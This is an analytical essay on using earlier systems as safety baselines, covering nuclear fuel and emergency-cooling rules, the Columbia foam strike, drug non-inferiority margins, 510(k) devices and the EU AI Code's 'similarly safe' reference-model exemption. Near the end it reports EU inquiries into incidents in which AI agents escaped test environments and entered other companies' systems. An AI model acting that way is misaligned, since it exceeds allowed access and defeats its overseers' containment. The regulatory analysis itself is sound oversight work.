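|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.000 |
| 200 | 0.902 | 0.887 | 0.016 |
| 500 | 0.866 | 0.831 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.814 | 0.755 | 0.059 |
| 2,000 | 0.730 | 0.642 | 0.089 |

The equivalence failed because boron has less effect in used fuel than in fresh fuel. Used fuel already contains other substances that absorb slow neutrons, which leaves fewer for the boron to absorb. Adding 500 parts per million of boron lowered k-effective by 0.062 for the used fuel but by 0.096 for its fresh-fuel substitute, so an analyst using the substitute would overstate the benefit of the boron by more than half. The error was larger for fuel with a higher burnup, and reached 0.100 at 50 gigawatt-days per tonne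 and 2,000 parts per million of boron.

Using the substitute could also change a decision. The researchers modelled an accident in which someone puts a fresh 4.5% assembly among used ones, and asked how much boron would keep k-effective below 0.93. With 200 parts per million, k-effective was 0.921 for the substitute, which meets the target, but 0.932 for the actual used fuel, which does not.

Other changes to the rack produced much smaller errors. When used fuel alternated with empty spaces, the substitute overestimated k-effective by 0.006, which is a cautious error. When the neighbours were more reactive than the used fuel, it underestimated k-effective by less than 0.002. An analyst who tried several loading patterns in pure water could have concluded that the substitution was robust. Validation therefore depends substantially on which inputs the analyst varies, because even many successful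 tests can miss a condition that causes a large error.

The laboratory did not consider this an urgent safety problem. Pools typically contained about 2,000 parts per million of boron, while safety analyses could take credit for only about 500, and the uncredited boron more than covered the error. That protection would shrink if licensees took credit for more of the boron. Kopp had required analysts to evaluate equivalent fuel in the actual storage rack, but an analyst could meet that requirement with a calculation in pure water and still miss the problem. By 2016, according to Jackson, NRC staff no longer accepted such equivalences without a significant penalty.

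### Crater and the Columbia foam strike

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used Crater, a formula fitted to impact tests, to estimate how deeply the foam could have damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. They normally used Crater for small debris such as ice.

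According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, the debris in those tests was no larger than about 3 cubic inches. The engineers' largest estimate of the foam's volume was 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as much, and the Board's own best estimate was about 400 times the size of the test debris. An error that hardly mattered for small debris could have been very large for the foam, and the tests could not show its direction.

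Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers discounted this result because the model had overestimated damage in earlier tests, which led them to regard it as conservative, and because it left out a dense, strong layer at the bottom of each tile. They judged that the foam had not penetrated to the shuttle's skin.

Both reasons had some basis, but the evidence that Crater was conservative came from much smaller debris. The engineers assumed that it would err in the same direction for the foam, much as a licensee assumes that a program's bias will be the same for two fuels. They knew that the strike was well outside the test data and said so on a slide for managers, where they also gave both volumes. But this was the last point on the slide, and the title emphasised the model's conservatism.

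Crater also applied only to tiles, but the fatal damage was to a reinforced carbon panel on the front edge of the wing. The engineers used a separate model, based on ice impacts, for those panels. Columbia broke up during its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. That July, investigators fired a piece of foam at a panel of the same kind, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

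## Setting the baseline, the permitted change and the conditions

A validated comparison gives the licensee the size of a change and its uncertainty. The regulator still has to decide whether the change is acceptable. In fuel storage, the limit of 0.95 helps the regulator decide. Other safety questions have no fixed limit, or have one so distant that small changes could accumulate for years before reaching it. In those cases, somebody has to choose the baseline, the largest permitted worsening, and the duties that come with the permission.

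### Choosing a non-inferiority margin

Medicine has a standard way of setting the permitted worsening. When an effective drug exists, researchers often cannot ethically give patients a placebo, so they use the existing drug as the baseline for the new one. Because no trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal, the company tries to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The company fixes this margin before the trial, because if it had already seen a loss of 4 points, it would be tempted to choose a margin of 5.

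Suppose the existing drug cures 80% of patients and the margin is 5 percentage points. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, the new drug cures 79%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a gain of about 2.5 points to a loss of 4.5. The new drug passes because the whole interval is within the 5-point margin. With 500 patients in each group, the same cure rates give an interval from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 6, and the drug fails. The difference between the drugs is not statistically significant in the smaller trial, but that doesn't show that they are equivalent, because the interval includes losses of up to 6 points.

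The margin has to be smaller than the existing drug's benefit. The starting point in FDA guidance from 2016 is a cautious estimate of that drug's advantage over placebo in earlier trials. If placebo cures 60% of patients, the advantage is about 20 points, but the earlier trials might reliably support only 14. A new drug that passed with a margin of 14 would probably have some effect, but it could lack most of the existing drug's benefit. The company therefore chooses a smaller margin on clinical grounds, often one that preserves at least half of the advantage. Half would be 7 points here, so a margin of 5 is reasonable.

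Even a reasonable margin can fail if each new drug becomes the baseline for the next, a problem researchers call "biocreep". Over four successive drugs, the cure rate could fall from 80% to 75%, 70%, 65% and then 60%. Each drug would be within the margin of its predecessor, but the fourth would be no better than placebo.

Actual drift would usually be slower than that. With 1,000 patients in each group, a drug that is really 5 points worse has about a 2.5% chance of passing, and one that is 1 point worse has about a 60% chance. But if the regulator ignored the uncertainty in the observed loss, a drug that was 5 points worse would pass about half the time.

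The simplest protection is to compare every new drug with the original one. If that is no longer practical, the regulator can set a single allowance for the whole series. If the first drug used 2 points of a 5-point allowance, later drugs would have 3 left.

### Judging an increase together with the total

Nuclear regulators have a similar problem with changes that slightly raise the risk of an accident. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, adopted in 1998, explains how the agency judges such changes. Its third revision is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (NRC, 2018). A probabilistic risk assessment is a model that combines the chances of equipment failures and human errors to estimate how often accidents would happen. One of its main results is core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year of reactor operation that seriously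 damage the fuel. A frequency of 10⁻⁵ means one such accident in 100,000 reactor-years. The guide also uses the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material.

| Increase in core-damage frequency, per reactor-year | Increase in large-early-release frequency, per reactor-year | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10⁻⁶ ("very small") | Up to 10⁻⁷ | The NRC can consider it whatever the plant's total |
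| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ ("small") | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | The NRC considers it if the total core-damage frequency is below 10⁻⁴ and the total release frequency below 10⁻⁵ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | The NRC does not normally consider it |

Suppose a change would add 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the core-damage frequency. At a plant with a total of 4 × 10⁻⁵, the new total would be 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the NRC could consider the change. At a plant with a total of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, the same change would normally be unacceptable. The NRC could consider a change that added only 5 × 10⁻⁷ at either plant.

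The NRC deliberately exempted very small increases from the limit on the plant's total. The draft guide required that increases "and their cumulative effect" be small, and it set the baseline values of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ (NRC, 1997). The NRC's commissioners then approved very small increases regardless of the plant's total, provided that licensees tracked the cumulative effect and NRC staff monitored it. Without that tracking, repeated small increases could raise the total almost without limit. For example, twenty increases of 5 × 10⁻⁷ add up to 10⁻⁵, ten times the "very small" threshold.

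The July 2026 proposal applies the same principle to a new rule, 10 CFR 50.46a, a voluntary alternative to the present rule on emergency core cooling that would require less demanding analysis of breaks in the largest pipes. Licensees could use this flexibility to modify their plants. For most of these modifications, they would have to compare the total increase in risk with the "very small" threshold. The NRC explains that if licensees judged each change separately, several acceptable increases could add up to a significant one.

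The choice of 10⁻⁶ for this rule follows the same reasoning as a drug margin. The NRC estimates that the large breaks in question occur on the order of 10⁻⁵ times per reactor-year. If the permitted increase in core damage frequency were also 10⁻⁵, a licensee could give up all protection against these breaks and still pass, because core damage from every break would add only about 10⁻⁵. With a limit of 10⁻⁶, the protection would still have to work in roughly nine breaks out of ten.

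A licensee whose risk-assessment process the NRC had approved could make some small changes without individual approval. Each change would have to add less than 10⁻⁷ to the core-damage frequency and less than 10⁻⁸ to the release frequency, and be permissible under 10 CFR 50.59. Eleven changes that each added 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ to the core-damage frequency would together exceed the "very small" threshold, so the licensee would have to report such changes periodically. The NRC expects most of them to add far less than the maximum.

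Licensees may also want to offset an increase in risk with an unrelated improvement. For example, one modification might add 4 × 10⁻⁶ while a new backup pump removes 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, leaving a net increase of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The NRC wants to allow such combinations because they encourage licensees to look for ways to reduce risk. But the total can be acceptable even if the changes create a new weakness, such as making a single type of accident much more likely. The proposal would therefore require the NRC to review any combination that included unrelated changes.

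As under the proposed changes to 10 CFR 50.59, licensees would also need to have an acceptable risk assessment and preserve safety margins and defence in depth.

### The 50°F rule for errors in accident models

The running total in Regulatory Guide 1.174 measures changes to the plant. The federal rule on emergency core cooling, 10 CFR 50.46, has one for changes to the tool, in this case the models that licensees use to show that they meet the 2,200°F limit on cladding temperature.

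The July 2026 text of *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a licensee to estimate how every error in such a model, and every change to it, affects the peak cladding temperature. An error or change is significant if it moves the temperature by more than 50°F. Several smaller ones are significant together if "the sum of the absolute magnitudes" of their effects exceeds 50°F, so increases and decreases do not cancel out.

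Suppose an accepted analysis gives 2,000°F, and the licensee then finds two errors.

| Correction | Effect | Corrected temperature | Net change | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in a heat-transfer formula | +40°F | 2,040°F | +40°F | 40°F |
| Wrong data for a pump | −30°F | 2,010°F | +10°F | 70°F |

The net change is only 10°F and the result is still 190°F below the limit, but the sum of 70°F exceeds the 50°F trigger, so the licensee has to report to the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. If the sum had been 50°F or less, an annual report would have been enough.

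Counting this way makes sense because two large errors give reason to doubt the model even if they cancel. The corrections are also only estimates. If the first error were actually +50°F and the second −22°F, the net change would be +28°F, nearly three times the original figure. Offsetting is easier to defend under Regulatory Guide 1.174, because a new pump makes the plant safer, whereas a second error in the opposite direction doesn't make a model more reliable.

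The NRC gives similar reasons in its account of the 1988 rulemaking that introduced these reports. Significant errors raise questions about the whole model, and even minor changes mean it is no longer the model the agency reviewed. Errors can also arise when a licensee extends a model to uses that the original review did not cover.

The rule also keeps the absolute limit. If a plant's calculated temperature is 2,190°F and a correction adds 20°F, the correction is below the 50°F trigger, but the new result of 2,210°F exceeds the limit. The licensee must then propose immediate steps to show compliance or to change the plant's design or operation.

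According to the NRC, some licensees have misunderstood what happens between these two thresholds, believing that a significant error required no schedule for re-analysis as long as the temperature stayed below 2,200°F. This reading is understandable because the wording mentions re-analysis or other action "as may be needed to show compliance". The NRC disagrees with it, but has accepted schedules of up to four years and re-analyses much narrower than a full application of the model.

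Licensees have also been unsure which temperature to measure changes from. The proposed 10 CFR 50.46a would use the value in the updated safety analysis report and have licensees revise it after each reported change. This keeps the baseline current, but works only if the running sum of changes doesn't restart at each revision. Otherwise the calculated temperature could change by 40°F every year without ever reaching the trigger.

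For smaller breaks, the proposal would also count as significant a total change of more than 1 percentage point in the calculated fraction of cladding that reacts with steam. In the calculation, an error can keep the cladding hot for longer without raising its peak temperature, and the extra time lets more of the metal react and become brittle. Licensees that adopted the new rule would have 60 days to report instead of 30.

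These details may change. In slides on the proposal, the NRC asks how it could match reporting duties to the importance of an error. Power Magazine reported that the agency was aiming for its commissioners to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### Fuel that conducts heat less well as it ages

Several approved fuel codes left out an effect, and the omission tested this reporting system. Uranium dioxide pellets conduct heat less well as they burn, because radiation damages their structure and fission products build up inside them. This makes the centre of the pellet hotter. If a pipe breaks, the extra stored heat flows into the cladding and can raise its peak temperature.

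A simplified formula gives a sense of the size. For a solid pellet that produces heat evenly and has the same conductivity throughout,

centre temperature − surface temperature = q / 4πk,

where q is the heat produced per metre of fuel rod and k is the conductivity. With q at 20,000 watts per metre and k at 3 watts per metre per degree, the centre is about 530°C hotter than the surface. If the conductivity falls by a quarter, the difference rises to about 707°C.

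NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2013), the transcript of a meeting on the problem, records how the codes came to omit the effect. When the NRC approved them, the test data were inconclusive. The best evidence came from the Halden research reactor in Norway, where instruments measured the temperature at the centre of fuel rods during operation. Before 1990, those measurements covered fuel only up to a burnup of about 40 gigawatt-days per tonne. An NRC official showed a chart of the measurements marked with each code's approval date. When the NRC approved the older General Electric code, there were no measurements from highly burned fuel to check its predicted temperatures against.

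Sam Armijo, a committee member, reasonably objected that if developers had fitted the codes to other measurements from highly burned fuel, such as the amount of gas that escapes from the pellets, the loss of conductivity should already be "buried" in the results. The official replied that the fit could make the gas release correct while leaving the fuel temperature too low. Gas escapes more easily from hot fuel, so a code that underestimates the temperature needs an exaggerated gas model to match the data. Any result that depended on the heat stored in the fuel could still be wrong.

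In a relative comparison of two fuel designs at the same burnup, much of the effect missing from these codes might cancel. But if a licensee used one of the codes to justify keeping fuel in the reactor for longer, the code would not account for the older fuel's greater loss of conductivity compared with the baseline fuel.

By February 2013, the NRC had received 50 to 60 reports about the problem. The estimated effects ranged from little or nothing to "200 or 300 degrees". If these are degrees Fahrenheit on the calculated cladding temperature, the largest effects were four to six times the reporting trigger, and an increase of 300°F would take a plant with a calculated temperature of 2,000°F over the limit.

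Fuel suppliers estimated the effect calculation by calculation. Some results remained conservative despite the error, and others needed a correction factor. Some licensees with Westinghouse models also took credit for the lower power that older fuel produces, which offset part of the increase. Taking this credit is physically reasonable, but it is also a reason for adding the absolute values of the changes, because a large penalty and a large credit can produce a small net change that depends on both estimates being right.

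The suppliers' actions varied, and NRC staff told the committee that they had not yet reached a conclusion about them. For significant errors, the reporting rule required a proposed schedule for re-analysis or other action. Suppliers eventually replaced the old fuel codes with new ones that account for the loss of conductivity.

### Checking with the regulator's own code

The NRC has its own fuel code, FRAPCON, so it did not have to depend entirely on the suppliers' estimates. Running a regulator's own tool on a licensee's problem is called a confirmatory analysis. FRAPCON already accounted for the loss of conductivity, using a formula fitted to measurements, so NRC staff could use it to see how far the older codes underestimated fuel temperatures.

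A confirmatory code should be designed for accuracy rather than caution. Suppose a supplier calculates a fuel temperature of 1,200°C and the regulator's code gives 1,300°C. If the regulator's code has no known bias, the difference suggests that the supplier's result is too low. But if the code includes an unknown amount of caution, the regulator can't tell whether the difference comes from that caution or from an error in the supplier's calculation.

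A 2009 review published by the NRC aimed to remove this kind of caution from FRAPCON and a companion code. According to its foreword, regulators' tools tend to become conservative because the regulations are. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared each part of the codes with the data originally used to develop it and with any newer data they could find, then corrected the parts that turned out to be biased. They also varied the manufacturing dimensions, physical models and power history to see how much each affected the results that matter to regulators.

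However, the check is not fully independent. FRAPCON's developers validated its temperature predictions against Halden measurements because they could not measure the temperature inside the fuel anywhere else. Suppliers also used Halden data for their newer codes, so the codes could share an error. One of the developers told the committee that the Halden tests were "not 100 percent prototypic" of commercial reactors. Their main purpose was to isolate one effect at a time.

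Limits, like codes, can become outdated. NRC's *Establishing Analytical Limits for Zirconium-Based Alloy Cladding* (2026) describes experiments on the point at which cladding becomes brittle. When new, modern types of cladding withstand more oxidation than the older types on which the present limit is based. But cladding absorbs hydrogen as it corrodes during normal use, which makes it brittle sooner, and as little as 100 parts per million of hydrogen cancels the improvement. A licensee could therefore measure its margin accurately, but from a limit that suits new cladding better than used cladding.

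### Turning assumptions into conditions

The fuel codes stayed approved while evidence against them accumulated at Halden during the 1990s. A regulator can reduce the risk of this happening by listing the assumptions behind an approval and requiring the licensee to keep checking them.

The proposed emergency-cooling rule does this for pipe inspections. Its lighter treatment of large breaks depends on estimates that such breaks are very rare. The experts who made those estimates assumed that plants would keep inspecting their pipes at the traditional rate, such as once every ten years. But the industry has been working to reduce inspections, and the NRC says nobody knows how longer intervals would affect the estimates. Under one existing inspection programme, a plant might not inspect certain welds in its largest pipes at all.

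The proposal would therefore make inspection a condition. A licensee would have to examine an approved sample of the relevant welds before using the new rule, and again in every later inspection period. It would have to report the results, and any effect on the assumption that large breaks are rare, within 120 days of the refuelling or maintenance shutdown. It would also need leak detection for these pipes. Before any later change to the plant, the licensee would have to check that the estimates still applied. An increase in power, for example, could raise temperatures and coolant flow enough to affect the estimates.

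The conditions on a relative comparison from an unqualified tool could follow the same pattern. If the argument depends on two fuels having similar burnup, the approval should state the permitted range. If the argument depends on the trial having only four assemblies, as at Vogtle, a larger trial should need a new decision. The licensee should also have to reopen the comparison when new measurements cast doubt on the tool.

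### Medical devices cleared by comparison

The United States admits most medical devices that need premarket review by comparing them with devices already on the market. The manufacturer submits a notification under section 510(k) of the federal drug and device law and names an older device, called a predicate. The FDA clears the new device if it is "substantially equivalent", meaning that it has the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technology or a different technology that raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the technology differs, the manufacturer also has to show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Many notifications rely on laboratory tests and include no clinical trial.

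The system dates from 1976, when Congress first gave the FDA broad powers over devices. Thousands of devices were already on sale, and it would have been unfair to demand full trials from a new competitor but not from a nearly identical existing product. The older devices became the first predicates. A newly cleared device can then serve as a predicate itself, creating a chain in which each product resembles the one before. The last device may differ greatly from the first, whose safety the FDA may never have thoroughly assessed.

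Artificial hips with a metal ball in a metal socket are the best-known example. As the surfaces rub together, they can release particles of cobalt and chromium that damage the surrounding tissue and bone. The FDA cleared one such hip, DePuy's ASR XL, in 2005 without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after British registry data showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years, compared with the British benchmark at the time of no more than 10% in ten years. Surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of the company's ASR hips worldwide, including a related model that was never sold in the United States.

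Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, traced the ASR XL's ancestry through 95 earlier devices, going back more than five decades. Some of the early metal hips had gone out of use long before. The ASR XL combined features from different ancestors, so evidence about each part did not establish how the whole would perform. The effects of a large metal ball, a shallow socket and an extra metal joint can depend on one another, as can the effects of changes to a fuel rod.

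Comparing a device with a predicate had another weakness besides accumulated drift. The manufacturer could often establish equivalence from design features and laboratory tests, without finding out how well the predicate had worked in patients, whereas a drug company in a non-inferiority trial has to measure the baseline drug's performance alongside its own drug's. Even a voluntary recall did not automatically disqualify a device as a predicate.

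In 2011, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, recommended replacing 510(k) clearance. It argued that comparing a device with an unassessed predicate could not establish that the device was safe and effective. The FDA disagreed that clearance should be abolished but accepted that the process needed improvement. Manufacturers argued that requiring a trial for every small modification would delay useful products, and that a predicate's years of ordinary use are valuable evidence.

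Recall figures give some support to both sides. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had placed in its most serious category, and found that 80 (71%) involved devices cleared through 510(k). But the FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year this way and fully approves only a few dozen, so the recall rate per cleared device is low. However, recalls reflect only the problems that somebody notices. Joint registries in Australia and Britain played a large part in exposing the problems with the ASR hips, and the United States had no comparable national registry at the time.

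The defence is strongest for small changes to devices with a good, well-documented record. It is much weaker for a permanent implant with a new combination of features, because its failures may take years to appear and require surgery to correct.

The FDA has changed how it regulates metal-on-metal hips. In 2011 it ordered manufacturers to study patients who already had them, and in 2016 it required full premarket approval for any that companies wanted to keep selling. It also tightened the general clearance process. Guidance from 2014 stopped manufacturers from using one predicate for the intended use and a different one for the technology. In 2018 the agency reported that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and it considered publishing a list of such devices to push manufacturers towards newer ones.

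A newer predicate is not necessarily a better baseline, since it may come at the end of a longer chain of comparisons. The FDA's 2023 draft guidance recommended choosing predicates that perform at least as well as expected and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. In 2019 the FDA had also begun letting manufacturers of some well-understood devices meet performance criteria set by the agency instead of comparing their devices directly with a predicate. Those criteria prevent drift because they don't change each time the FDA clears another device, but the FDA can write them only where it already knows what good performance looks like.

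## Using an earlier AI model as the baseline

The FDA clears many medical devices because they resemble devices already on the market. European rules for advanced AI models contain a similar provision, and some AI developers have decided how much to test a new model by comparing it with their earlier ones. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method.

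### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" provision

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 offers one way to meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and the Commission has confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, that chapter's drafters said they assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

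Before releasing a model, a signatory has to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and normally has independent outside experts test the model. The signatory can skip some of this work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The conditions are in an appendix to the Code. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial copy of the final text.

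A model can serve as a reference only if it was on the market before the Code's publication or has completed the full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found the risks acceptable and the AI Office must have received the Model Report. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable.

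The AI Office has to receive the report but doesn't have to approve it. The baseline is therefore a model that its developer has accepted, whereas in the fuel-storage examples the regulator had accepted the baseline. A model from before July 2025 may never have been assessed under the Code, much as devices sold before 1976 became the first predicates. The condition about reasonable grounds gives some protection, but there may be no known grounds for concern about a model that nobody has tested thoroughly. This gap matters more for small, cheap models, which might pass the comparison, than for new flagship models, which would usually fail it because they would score higher than a model from early 2025.

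The Code presumes that a developer knows enough about its own models. It presumes the same for any other model if the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers set during training). A competitor's model available only through a website would rarely qualify. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but these don't reveal its training data or the results of its developer's tests.

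### What the new model has to show

The new model has to meet three conditions for each risk. One is that the developer doesn't foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen. For example, a model that can operate a computer unsupervised for days might allow a kind of cyberattack that was impossible with a reference model that could only chat, regardless of how the two models score on tests. Another is that the developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

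The remaining condition is that the new model's scores on benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially increase the risk.

A rule about all the scores would be very strict if taken literally. Suppose two models are equally capable and the developer runs ten independent benchmarks. The new model would be ahead on about five of them by chance, and the probability that it would be ahead on none is about one in a thousand. So the result of most comparisons between similar models will depend on the permitted tolerance, and the Code gives no figure for "negligible", "minor" or "material". It also doesn't require developers to set the tolerance before they see the scores, as a drug company must in a non-inferiority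 trial.

The Code separately requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what the developer knows about the reference model. Suppose the reference model scores 40%, the new model scores 41%, and the difference is uncertain by 3 points either way. The true increase could be as large as 4 points, and the requirement makes more sense if that uncertainty counts against the new model. If a developer could instead call the scores equal because the difference is within the margin of error, a noisier benchmark would make that claim easier to support.

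Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its prompts and tools and scores its answers, and on elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's best performance. The Code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation but does not explicitly require both models to run in the same harness. Suppose the reference model scored 40% a year ago, and the new one scores 45% in a better harness. The developer reruns the reference model in the better harness and gets 46%, so the new model passes because it scores no higher than the reference. But if the developer had set 45% as the highest acceptable score, the rerun shows that the reference model was over the limit all along, and it may no longer be a valid reference.

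Each comparison covers only one version of each model, and a model can have many versions. A version with safety filters may score low because it refuses to answer, so comparing a filtered new model with an unfiltered reference could hide an increase in capability.

### Which duties fall away

| Duty | When the developer is exempt |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation before release | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe |
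| Free access for external evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe |
| An updated Model Report every six months, for the developer's most capable models | If the model is similarly safe on every identified risk |
| A published summary of the Model Report | If the model is similarly safe |
| A published summary of the developer's general safety framework | If all its models are similarly safe |

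The developer must still submit a Model Report that justifies its choice of reference model and its claim of similarity. The developer must also monitor the model, report serious incidents, and update the report if something undermines its safety argument. The AI Office can therefore examine the claim. The public has much less information, because the exemption also removes the summary where a developer might have disclosed its reliance on a comparison.

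The main argument for the exemption is that it saves effort. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a developer that updated a model every month would need almost continuous outside testing of versions that hardly differed. Qualified evaluators are also scarce enough that the Code has a separate exemption for developers that search for one without success. Their time is probably better spent on models with new capabilities.

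However, a developer could have a lighter external evaluation instead of none. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators can question the model and read its answers but learn little about how it works. The paper suggests that this level might suit a minor update. But evaluators who see only a sample of answers can't be very confident that a dangerous capability is absent. Many evaluations are also already hurried. For example, two outside organisations had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even so, a brief outside test could catch a large change that the developer had missed, and the full exemption removes that chance.

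### Comparing B with A, and C with B

Suppose model A has had a full assessment and scores 40% on a benchmark of cyberattack skills. Model B scores 42%, and its developer treats the increase as minor. If model C is then compared with B, it could score 44% and still show only a 2-point rise. After five such steps from A, a model could score 50%, though no comparison showed a larger rise than that. Successive drugs or devices can drift in the same way.

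The Code allows it only if B has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", as a reference model from after July 2025 must. The Code can be read either way on whether B has done so.

The argument that B has completed the full process starts from the Code's requirement that every model go through it before release. B's developer identified the risks, analysed them and found them acceptable. It left out external evaluation only because the rules for the process allowed this. So B's developer did everything the process required, and C's developer may use B as a reference.

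The argument against relies on the rule that if a reference model loses its status, the developer of a model that depended on it may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process. This implies that a similarly safe model has not yet completed the full process. B would then not qualify as a reference, and C's developer would have to compare C directly with A, where the increase is 4 points instead of 2.

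The second reading is more convincing because it relies on wording written specifically for similarly safe models. It also prevents most of the drift, since every model has to stay close to one that had a full assessment. But the Code never states that a similarly safe model can't be a reference, and a developer could defend the first reading in good faith. The AI Office could settle the question with one sentence of guidance.

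Neither reading protects against an error in A's own assessment. If weak elicitation hid a dangerous capability in A, the same tests may miss it in B and C, and all three will look equally safe. When somebody discovers the error, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the missing work, and B can stay on the market with the reduced checks in the meantime. If C depended on B, and the developer did not reconsider B until the end of its six months, C could stay on the market for up to a year.

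### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model.

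Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had replied by November and that the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She described external testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. A company that had not used external evaluators might well cite the "similarly safe" exemption in its reply.

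The Commission had also just sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said investigations were possible. A serious incident involving a reference model could also affect comparisons, because it may give reasonable grounds to doubt that the model's risks are acceptable.

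As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have ruled publicly on any "similarly safe" claim. The number of developers that have made one is not publicly known, because the claims are in reports to the AI Office.

### The marginal safety claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish an absolute safety claim from a "marginal safety claim", a claim that a system is at least as safe as a named comparator. The comparator can be an earlier version, another AI system or a process carried out by people.

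They recommend marginal claims where nobody can define a correct answer or measure absolute safety. The developer first has to justify the comparator and show that both systems face the same tasks, data and working conditions. It then gathers several kinds of evidence:

- how consistent the system's answers are when someone rephrases a question
- how it performs on controlled tests of relevant skills
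- how it behaves when people or other AI systems try to make it fail
- what experts conclude about the likelihood of harm.

The developer combines the results and shows, with a stated level of confidence, that any worsening is smaller than a set margin. The supporting file should include the test procedures, data, logs, scripts and independent audits.

This is much more than the light benchmarks in the EU Code. But Lee and colleagues ask for less when a developer updates an existing system. Their pattern for updates calls for "no statistically significant degradation" from the earlier version, plus controlled release procedures and continued monitoring. As with the drug trials, finding no significant difference doesn't establish equivalence, so this condition is weaker than a fixed margin.

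Their worked example shows how easily a margin can be misapplied or set too wide. A government replaced one of two human reviewers of supplier bids with an AI model. In a trial on 200 invented bids, average inconsistency was 3.0% between pairs of human reviewers and 2.8% between a human and the AI model, a change of −0.2 percentage points. The margin was supposed to apply to this change, but the study's summary of the margin test compares the 2.8% with a margin of 5%. A 5-point margin on the change would allow inconsistency to rise from 3% to 8%.

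Consistency is also an incomplete measure of safety in this example, because a human and an AI model that both favour large suppliers would agree with each other while treating small ones unfairly.

The same researchers reviewed 112 studies, which often made comparative claims without stating what assurance the baseline itself had. Fewer than about one in ten linked their safety claims to monitoring after release, which might eventually reveal an error in the baseline. The EU Code handles baselines better, since it at least sets conditions for the reference model.

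### How developers decide what to retest

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment of a new model if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Anthropic defined this as either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as raw computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

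This rule deals with drift more clearly than the EU Code does. If two successive updates each doubled effective compute, neither would reach the fourfold threshold on its own, but the second would still need a comprehensive assessment because the increase is measured from the last fully assessed model. The six-month limit was a further check in case the compute measure missed something.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Claude Opus 4, met neither criterion, but Anthropic ran automated tests anyway. It also kept the stricter safeguards introduced for Opus 4, because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached a fixed threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons. The comparison affected how much testing the update needed, but the safeguards required by the threshold stayed in place.

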